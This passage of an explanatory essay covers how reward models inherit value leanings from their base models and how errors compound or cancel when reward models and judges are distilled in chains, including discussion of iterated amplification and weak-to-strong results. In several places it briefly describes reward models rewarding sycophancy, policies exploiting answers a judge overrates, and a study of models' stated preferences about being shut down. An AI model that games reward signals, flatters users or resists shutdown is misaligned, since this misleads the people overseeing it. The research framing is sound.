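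The notes show how knowledge was lost along the chain. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, 89% of the facts stated correctly in one note were also correct in the next. Only 14% of missing facts appeared in the next note, and 60% of false ones were repeated. The chain lost almost nothing in games that the single agent had solved within two attempts. It lost the most in games that took longer, because a rule that takes several games to work out at first looks like unexplained observations, which writers tend to leave out.

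Unlike reward models, these agents kept the same weights and chose what to write. Each one also gained new evidence by playing, so the chains improved over time. R2 and R3 gain no such evidence in a straight chain.

But R3 is in a similar position to an agent that sees only the last note. H, the original human labels, corresponds to the full record. If a pattern in H is too faint for R1 to learn, R1's labels won't contain it, and even a much more capable R2 could find it only by going back to H.

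## The base model as the assumption a reward model starts from

The comparison with iterated learning suggests that a reward model's prior comes mostly from its base model. If so, reward models built on different base models should still rank answers differently after training on the same labels.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They computed each model's score for every token in its fixed vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. This method, exhaustive token search, is guaranteed to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers that are one token long.

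Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to versions of "love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

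The researchers then measured how similar the rankings were for each pair of models. Sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variance in similarity (R² = .27). This figure is hard to interpret because closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted similarity much better. With both factors in the regression, R² rose to .80, but the coefficient for the base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard rank. In the regression that also included developer and size, the base model's effect was no longer significant at the 5% level.

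Models close in rank in this sample usually had the same base model. The three 27-billion-parameter Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and the one small Gemma model ranked 31st. Ten models are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Agency words and communion words

Christian and colleagues returned to the question in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), this time using two groups of words that psychologists call the "Big Two" rather than looking at individual words. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The researchers used a dictionary of both that psychologists had already compiled and validated. Many of its entries are stems, which the researchers completed by hand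 because an automatic search would have turned "win" into "winter".

They also replaced the single question with 54 variants, half about the best thing and half about the worst, with small changes of wording such as "greatest thing ever" and "best thing in the world". For each question, they took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words in the same ten reward models.

When the question was about the best thing, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to agency words would have ranked them highly for both questions.

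The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), which the researchers call a medium effect. Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, on average, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

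A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the result for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best or worst thing. Those results may reflect how readily a model accepts certain words as answers, rather than what it favours.

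The ten models are also not fully independent. Skywork made three of them, and a fourth, URM, starts from the weights of one of those three. Stronger evidence comes from the base models and from new reward models that the researchers trained under controlled conditions.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should appear in the base models before any preference training. Christian and colleagues calculated the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer to the same questions. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, and so did the pretrained-only versions.

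The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the two families without choosing any words in advance. They did this by treating the difference between two language models as a reward model. Suppose a policy starts as model 1 and learns to maximise its reward minus β times its KL divergence from model 1. The best possible policy gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

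π₁(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₁ is model 1's probability and r is the reward. If the resulting policy is model 2, solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula gives the reward that would have trained Gemma into Llama, although nobody did this training. This is called an implicit reward.

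The raw formula gives too much weight to answers that neither model is likely to produce. If a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other, the logarithm of the ratio is 9.2. For a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it is only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the word a score of 0.44 and the symbol a score near zero. To test this measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they used the same prompt format as in training, all ten words appeared in the measure's top ten.

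The token with the highest implicit reward going from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama models and three Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. There is no sign that the difference disappears in larger language models, although the comparison doesn't show how much of it would remain in reward models built on them.

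### How much preference data it takes

For the controlled runs, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, settings and number of steps for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork preferences, and others on samples of between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

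In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. It stabilised about a third of the way through training but never closed. Each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

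These runs are also relevant to chains of reward models, because ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, had produced roughly 70% of the Skywork labels. They come close to a single link in such a chain, with one teacher's labels training two students that have different base models. The Gemma-based student kept its leaning toward communion even though most of its labels came from a Llama-based teacher. However, few of ArmoRM's pairs are likely to have tested agency against communion, so its labels may have put little pressure on that leaning.

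More data helped, and its source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Two other results suggest that this number is not a general threshold:

- **Qwen.** A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the other two did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it was still there after about 100,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.
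- **Regularised models.** Two existing reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take more targeted experiments.

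The researchers acknowledge several limits. They studied only a few dimensions of value, and offsetting a base model's influence on many dimensions at once might take more data. Their controlled runs used only small models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The answers were single words, although the 2025 study had found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens. Each point in their comparison of data quantities comes from a single trained model, so some differences could be due to chance. They trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full training might move a model further from its starting point.

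The format of the questions may also matter. All 54 prompts ask for the best or worst thing in one word. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked chat models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, using five kinds of prompt. Among the models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance between models' preferences depended on the kind of prompt. The study measured chat models' choices rather than reward models' scores, but it is a reason to repeat the agency and communion tests with ordinary questions and full-length answers.

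### What else a reward model starts with

Developers usually build reward models on instruction-tuned models, so a reward model's prior includes whatever that tuning added. Bhatia and colleagues found that instruction tuning can quickly and substantially change the values a model expresses. When they tuned a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. When they tuned the same model on the synthetic Alpaca dataset, the probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

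Later training on standard preference data did little to change these stances. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the chosen and rejected answers in such data usually express nearly the same values, so training on the comparison does little to change a model's stances. The same would apply to a reward model.

*RewardBench 2* shows how much the starting model affects a reward model's abilities. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the original test, researchers trained reward models on the same combined preference data from several starting points. These are the scores of the best model from each:

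| Starting model | Average | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

The reward models built on the two instruction-tuned models had almost the same average score, but the Qwen-based one scored about ten points higher on mathematics and about ten points lower on safety. A developer who looked only at the average could treat the two as interchangeable.

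Policies depend on their starting model in a similar way. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models scenarios in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chose from eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and the impression it made.

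Researchers trained policies from Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, using two algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, UltraFeedback produced more informative policies than Anthropic's human-labelled data. But the Qwen policies generally remained more informative than the Llama ones, and training did not bring the two families' overall profiles together. The exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that a policy's responses seemed meant to project, which ended near the same value in all four reinforcement-learning runs. So the starting model's influence can persist on some measures and disappear on others within the same training run.

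How easily later data can override an earlier preference also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model on survey questions answered with different mixtures of the Democratic and Republican majority views. The copies ranged from agreeing almost entirely with one party to almost entirely with the other. The researchers then trained them again on new mixtures.

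When the second stage taught the models to reproduce answers directly, a nearly even mixture made every copy roughly neutral, whatever its earlier leaning. When it used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, a balanced mixture barely changed the copies' leanings, and the most partisan copies became neutral only when a clear majority of the new examples favoured the other party.

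DPO is the closer comparison for a reward model because both learn from pairs through a Bradley-Terry loss. But DPO also measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which standard reward-model training doesn't. A reward model may therefore lose an earlier preference more easily than these policies did.

### One base model throughout a chain, or several

None of these experiments trains a chain of reward models and measures the values at each link. What follows is therefore inference from the formula in the Gaussian example, where a student's preference is a weighted average of the labels (weight w) and its prior (weight 1 − w).

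Two reward models trained on the same labels make it possible to estimate w. If w is the same for both, subtracting one preference from the other removes the labels and leaves

gap after training = (1 − w) × gap between the priors

If training closes 70% of the gap, w is 0.7. On this reading, w was clearly below 1 for agency and communion after training on 77,000 Skywork pairs. The gap between Qwen and the other base models did not narrow, so w would be near 0 in that case if the assumptions held.

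Suppose w is 0.7 at every link. On a scale from communion (−1) to agency (+1), the annotators are at 0, a Llama-like base model is at +1 and a Gemma-like one is at −1. These are invented values, but they show how the order of the base models could matter:

| Base models of R1, R2 and R3 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Llama, Llama | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama, Gemma, Llama | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
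| Llama, Llama, Gemma | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

In the first chain, every link moves the score toward agency, by less each time because less distance remains. In the other two, links with a different base model move it toward communion instead. The third chain ends close to the annotators' score only because opposite errors happen to offset each other. In all three chains, the annotators' preference has a weight of 0.7³, or 34%, in R3. If they had been at +1 instead of 0, every figure in the last column would be 0.34 higher. Changing the base model can make the final scores look more balanced, but it doesn't restore any of the annotators' lost influence.

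It also cannot cancel a preference that all the available base models share. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to more common English words, sometimes even after allowing for how positive the words were. They suggest that this comes from pretraining, which teaches every language model how common words are. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Whether this comes from the base models or from the preference data, switching from Llama to Qwen would probably not remove it.

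A shared base model could also affect a chain when a teacher compares answers from several models. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever of two preference datasets they were trained on. Hidden traits, which seem to pass best between similar models, could add to this effect.

However, a teacher's preferences can still pass through its labels to a student with a different base model. When Liu and colleagues used Llama policies with known leanings as teachers, students built on Qwen and OLMo picked up those leanings, as did students built on Llama. A student on a new base model probably ends up with some preferences from its teacher and some from its base model.

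### Results that would contradict this

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) suggests a design for testing these predictions. To find out where cognitive biases in language models come from, the researchers tune two pretrained models separately on each model's instruction data, which gives four combinations. They then check whether the 32 biases they measure follow the pretrained model or the data. For a chain, the four combinations would be a Llama-based or Gemma-based R1 followed by a Llama-based or Gemma-based R2, with the same human labels at the start and the same pairs at every link.

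If R2 leaned the same way as its teacher regardless of its own base model, changing the base model would not replace one pull with another. If R2 and R3 in an all-Llama chain had the same agency and communion rankings as R1, the base model's pull would act once rather than at every link. An all-Llama chain that moved steadily toward communion would be even harder to reconcile with the inference, because something other than the base model would have to be causing the shift. The researchers would also need to run each combination several times. If repeated runs differed from each other as much as the Llama and Gemma chains did, the choice of base model would matter little in practice.

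Existing models allow a rough first check of this inference. ArmoRM's labels helped train two Skywork-Reward models, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other on Gemma 2. Christian and colleagues included all three in the ten models they tested, and the code and data are public. If the inference is right, the Gemma-based model should favour communion more than ArmoRM does, and the Llama-based model should not. The comparison would be imperfect because the Gemma-based model is more than three times the size of the other two, and people and GPT-4 supplied about a quarter of the labels.

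## How errors build up, or cancel, over repeated distillation

A base model pulls every student built on it in the same direction. Students also make errors that don't follow this pattern, and over several rounds of distillation these can add up, cancel out or stop growing. Which of these happens depends mostly on how the errors in one round relate to those in the next.

### Counting disagreements

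Suppose each student disagrees with its teacher about the winner in a share e of pairs. The last model can disagree with the first about a pair only if the winner changed on at least one teacher-student link. After k links, the two models therefore disagree on at most a share k × e of pairs. If e is 10%, they must agree on at least 50% of pairs after five links, but could disagree on every pair after ten. This worst case occurs when the students change the winner on entirely different pairs, so none reverses an earlier change.

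If errors hit pairs independently at random, some of them undo earlier ones. A pair keeps its original winner if the winner has flipped an even number of times, so

agreement = (1 + (1 − 2e)ᵏ) / 2

At an error rate (e) of 10% per link, agreement falls to 66% after five links and 55% after ten, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Real errors are probably spread less evenly, because a student is most likely to change the winner when its teacher scored the two answers almost equally. Suppose 20% of pairs are close calls that every student decides at random, and no student changes the winner in the rest. Each student still disagrees with its teacher on 10% of pairs, but the last model agrees with the first on 90%, however long the chain is.

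| Links | Worst case | Independent errors | Errors only on close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 55% | 90% |

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the preferred one. On 1,000 other pairs, the judge picked the more popular story 79% of the time. The researchers then used its labels to train smaller judges, and one with 4 billion parameters matched the large judge on 83.2% of the same 1,000 pairs. The small judge could therefore agree with the voters on anywhere from 62% to 96% of pairs, so errors could have built up or partly cancelled. If its disagreements with the large judge were independent of the large judge's errors, the figure would be 69%. Finding the actual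 figure requires comparing the small judge's choices with the original votes.

### Random errors and consistent ones

A student that learns from many labels can average out random errors. Suppose a teacher picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. If 100 training pairs pose the same kind of choice, the chance that at least half of their labels are wrong is less than one in a billion. A student that treats these pairs alike will learn the right preference. But if the teacher picks the worse answer whenever it is longer, the labels on those pairs all share the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it.

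Independent errors grow more slowly along a chain than errors that all push in the same direction. Suppose each link adds an error of about 0.1 to the score gap between two answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of links and reaches about 0.3 after nine. If every error favours the longer answer, the total over the same nine links is about 0.9.

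Random errors still accumulate if every student trains on the same number of labels. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training of generative models as a random walk, with the model's parameters taking a random step each generation. With a fixed amount of data, the model loses information steadily and irreversibly. More data in each generation makes the steps smaller. If a link's error variance is inversely proportional to its number of labels, and each link uses twice as many labels as the one before, the total variance stays below twice the first link's.

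This may be feasible with machine labels. A chain that began with ArmoRM's roughly 60,000 Skywork labels would need about 30 million at its tenth link, not much more than Skywork-Reward-V2 used. However, according to the paper, biased estimation speeds up the loss, so the data would have to grow even faster.

### Which preferences shrink first

Ridge regression is simple enough to solve exactly, and it shows how a chain can lose some preferences much faster than others. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, such as an answer's length or whether it cites sources, with a penalty λ that discourages large weights. Suppose the features vary independently in the training data. The strength of a feature, s², is the sum of its squared values over the training examples, so a feature that appears in few examples has a small s².

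When a student trains only on its teacher's scores for the same examples, each of its weights equals the teacher's weight multiplied by

s² / (s² + λ)

This follows from a formula for self-distillation, in which every student has the same architecture as its teacher. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) derive the formula in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*.

Suppose λ is 10. A feature with a strength of 90 has a factor of 0.9, so five rounds leave 59% of its weight. One with a strength of 10 has a factor of 0.5, so five rounds leave 3%. The first fit to the human labels shrinks the weights by the same factors. If the annotators cared equally about both features, R1 gives the well-tested one 1.8 times the weight of the other, and after five more rounds the ratio is 34. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would restore their overall size but not the equal weighting.

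A preference that few pairs test therefore vanishes first, even if the annotators held it strongly. The factor is the weight w from the Gaussian example with a prior mean of zero, so each preference in a chain has its own w.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a version in which the penalty changes from round to round. Each student is the smoothest function whose average squared error on its teacher's predictions stays within a fixed tolerance. As the predictions shrink, the same tolerance allows proportionally more shrinking, so the process speeds up. Eventually a function that predicts zero for everything falls within the tolerance, and the chain has collapsed. Before that happens, the chain is certain to last for at least

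(a − 1) / κ

rounds. Here a is the typical size of the original labels divided by the typical error that the tolerance allows, and κ is the strength of the strongest direction in the data divided by that of the weakest. If a is 10 and κ is 3, the chain lasts at least three rounds.

A few rounds of distillation can improve a model before further rounds damage it. Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave. Repeated distillation first brought the curve closer to the true wave, then flattened it too much, and the solution collapsed after the fourth fit. They also distilled image classifiers for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on test images rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined.

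These results apply most directly to chains in which each reward model is trained on the previous model's score gaps. With hard labels, even a tiny gap counts as a full win at every step, so the scores would not shrink to zero. But a student whose training penalises large weights would probably still underweight preferences that few pairs test.

### When shrinking removes noise

Shrinking can help because it removes noise along with the signal. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked out this trade-off for a single round. Their student minimises

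ξ × (loss on the teacher's predictions) + (1 − ξ) × (loss on the original labels)

Raising ξ from 0 to 1 makes the student less sensitive to noise in the original labels but moves its average estimate further from the truth. For a feature with a factor of 0.5 and a true weight of 1, the first fit gives an average weight of 0.5, and a second fit to the first one's predictions gives 0.25. The second fit reduces the expected squared error only if an unpenalized estimate would have a variance above 1.67, which means a standard deviation larger than the true weight.

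With very noisy labels, the best ξ can exceed 1, so the student moves away from the original labels. Das and Sanghavi found that values above 1 worked better on several classification datasets with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted. A student that learned only from its teacher's predictions did no better than the teacher when the labels were clean, but its advantage over the teacher grew with the share of corrupted labels.

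Human preference labels are noisy too, so R2 might improve on R1 simply by smoothing out noise. R1's scores add no new noise of this kind, so each later round has less noise left to remove and loses more of the signal.

Pareek and colleagues are more optimistic about repetition. They prove that many rounds can beat a single round by a factor as large as the number of input features, and on public regression datasets repeated distillation cut the error by up to 47%. But each of their students also has access to the original labels, and they tune ξ separately for each round to maximize validation accuracy. An extra round therefore cannot make the result worse, because some choice of ξ reproduces the earlier result. The largest gains also require the true preference to lie entirely along the strongest direction in the data. In a straight chain of reward models, ξ is 1 at every link, as in the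 analysis by Mobahi and colleagues.

### What selection does to the errors

The errors discussed so far occur on ordinary answers. Developers often use a reward model to pick the best answers, and the selected answers are disproportionately ones that the model overrates.

Suppose the true reward varies across answers with a variance of 1, and each link adds independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.25. After k links, the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25k, of which the true reward contributes 1. An answer that scores x points above average then has an expected true reward of

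x / (1 + 0.25k)

A point of apparent reward is worth 0.8 points of true reward after one link and 0.5 after four. This table shows what happens when a developer samples five answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Links | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true reward | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.95 | 67% |
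| 4 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.62 | 29% |

Scores rise along the chain while the choices get worse, so a developer who looked only at the latest reward model's scores would think the models were improving. The noise would grow more slowly if student models averaged some of it out. However, this simplified model understates the harm from heavy selection, because in it the true reward always rises with the score, whereas in experiments by Gao and colleagues the true reward eventually fell.

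Selection can also pass errors to the next link, as it may have done with the Magpie pairs. In this example, the highest-scoring of five answers is overrated by 0.26 points on average after one link. A student trained on many such answers is exposed to its teacher's errors more often than one trained on a random sample.

A student judge can agree more often with its teacher than another student does and still train a policy that the teacher rates lower. Raychev and colleagues compared small student judges that give a verdict immediately with ones that write out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the large teacher judge. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher peak ratings from the teacher. When a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a policy of the same size, the policy's rating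 peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With an immediate judge, it peaked at 961.

The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. The reasoning judges had learned only from verdicts. So had the student models of Liu, Yu and colleagues that reasoned without seeing their teacher's reasoning, and those students' policies also lost gold reward.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar split in language models trained on a teacher's ratings of their own answers. In one teacher-student pairing, the student's accuracy improved by 16.2 points. In another, the student learned the teacher's preferences but concentrated on a narrow set of defective answers that the teacher rated highly.

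### The argument over iterated distillation and amplification

Whether errors compound also matters for iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for AI alignment. In the amplification step, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, which work on parts of each question. In the distillation step, a new model learns to produce the same answers directly. Copies of the new model then help the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The proposal depends on each distillation preserving what matters about the amplified system, above all that its answers serve the person's intentions.

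Critics worry that small failures will compound. If each round changed 2% of yes-or-no judgements at random, agreement with the original would fall to 72% after 20 rounds. The new model's mistakes also affect the help the person receives in the next round, which could make those mistakes harder to notice. A model that copies its teacher well on average could still fail in rare situations where a mistake would be disastrous.

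Defenders reply that errors need not accumulate, since every round involves a person and an amplified teacher that should be more capable than the last student. Suppose each round corrects a share c of the existing errors and adds new errors on a share e of questions. The error rate then settles at

e / c

If e is 2% and c is 20%, the error rate stops growing at 10%. Combining several copies of a model can also reduce errors. If three copies each make independent errors 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting would not remove a consistent error that the copies share, because they would all vote for it.

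Much of this dispute is about the size of c, particularly whether a person who relies on models can detect errors those models share. A straight chain of reward models has no amplification step and no people after the first model, so only what a student learned in its own pretraining can correct errors.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much a capable student can correct. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on true labels and had them label new examples. They then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

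(student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 62% and the strong model 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap between the teacher and the strong model.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues also tested reward models, using human comparisons collected for ChatGPT as the true labels. The student reward models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, so they outperformed their teachers only slightly.

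When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the human labels often rose early in training and then fell as it learned its teacher's errors, even within the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires human labels. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, which surprised the researchers because larger models have more capacity to copy them.

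Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, three small steps worked better than one large step, but in preliminary experiments with reward models, bootstrapping brought no improvement. The reward model experiments closely resemble a straight chain of reward models tested against human labels. They suggest that adding links between a weak teacher and a strong student doesn't by itself recover more of what people preferred.

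These tests may not predict how a strong model would learn from human errors, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Weak models and people probably make different kinds of mistakes. Pretraining data also contain much human judgement, which may make it unusually easy for a student model to avoid a weak teacher's errors.

More recent results vary widely. The same calculation can be applied to figures from Le and colleagues (2026), where the students learned from a smaller reward model. On the HelpSteer3 dataset, the Llama student recovered about 32% of the gap, while the Qwen student did worse than its teacher. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the Llama student recovered the whole gap. These teachers were within about five points of the models trained directly on human labels, so the students had much less to correct than those of Burns and colleagues.

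### Reward models trained in sequence

A direct test of a chain would involve training at least three reward models in sequence and scoring each on held-out labels from the original annotators. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* comes close. The researchers trained a first reward model on 15% of a dataset's training labels, then ran three loops in which the model labelled the remaining pairs. In the first two loops, they kept pairs in which the model gave one answer a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other a probability below 0.45. In the third, they kept pairs whose answers were closer in quality if the model's scores for the two answers still differed by a set margin. They trained the model on these pairs together with data from earlier loops.

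The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which the models chose the preferred answer, averaged over three base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | After 15% of the labels | After the loops | Trained on all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | Crowdworkers | 57.5% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Reddit summaries | Paid labellers | 59.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
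| Stack Overflow | Users' votes | 67.6% | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 63.5% | 72.4% | 73.3% |

Agreement with the original labels rose, and the final models nearly matched those trained on every label. The first loop brought the largest gain, 4.5 points on average. The second loop brought the smallest gain and made one model worse. The third, which used harder pairs, raised accuracy again.

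Some of this gain may have little to do with the machine labels. The first models were unusually weak on the helpfulness data. By comparison, the small teachers of Le and colleagues chose the preferred answer about 70% of the time after training on half of a similar dataset. Further training may have helped the first models make better use of the information in their human labels.

The paper also offers a proof that accuracy never falls from one loop to the next. But the proof assumes that training on confident, mostly correct labels cannot make a model worse, which is what needs proving, and the model that got worse in the second loop is a counterexample.

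These loops also differ from a straight chain because every model kept training on earlier data and the filter removed pairs the model was unsure about. Their accuracy figures, like others, would not show sharpening or the loss of minority views.

He and colleagues report scores after every round of their self-training, although these come from RewardBench rather than from the original annotators:

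| Starting model | Original labels used | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| PairRM (0.4B) | None | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 |

The last row, which is the closest to a chain without human labels, shows that an overall score can rise while a particular preference reverses. PairRM was already a reward model, and He and colleagues trained it only on its own high-confidence labels. Its average score rose by 12 points, mainly because its accuracy on safety questions went from 39.8% to 88.9%. But its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, so it chose the worse answer more often than the better one. He and colleagues explain that RewardBench's ordinary chat questions favour longer answers and its difficult ones favour simpler answers, so a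 small model tends to improve on one at the expense of the other.

Greater confidence sometimes improved calibration in these experiments. Before self-training, the Gemma model's probabilities were too close to 50%. Three rounds of self-training on hard labels moved them further from 50%, and they then matched the actual share of correct answers more closely.

A small difference in method can determine whether machine labels help. Xu and colleagues label single answers as good or bad for a particular user. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, and ordinary Bradley-Terry scores are not. Without a correction for this problem, adding machine-labelled answers lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users in the training data. With a penalty that kept the average score of each pair near zero, adding them raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

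The source of the unlabelled answers mattered too. When Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the original labels, machine labels improved accuracy by 3.2 points if the unlabelled answers came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but by only 0.7 points if they all came from other models.

Filtering doesn't always prevent decline. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) tested four families of code-writing models that trained on their own output for five rounds. All four ended below their starting scores on two programming tests, whether the code was filtered by the models or by an outside check. Unlike reward models that label answers from other sources, these models generate their own training text, so their errors change the examples as well as the judgements about them.

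## Biases and hidden traits that pass through labels

A student trained on many labels can average out its teacher's random errors, but it will also learn any consistent preference in them. Some of these preferences, such as one for bulleted lists, are easy to find once researchers look for them, while others leave no trace that a reader could see in the data.

### Features that reward models overrate

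*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. This gave pairs of rewritten answers that ideally differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

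The researchers gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on the Skywork collection. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structure.

The researchers also measured how well the presence of a feature predicted which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

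The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured like a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these choices to human annotators and conclude that reward models turn slight human leanings into strong ones. But ArmoRM, itself a reward model, produced roughly 70% of the Skywork labels. The figures therefore mostly describe the preferences ArmoRM passed to models trained on its labels, and they don't show whether ArmoRM's own annotators had the same leanings.

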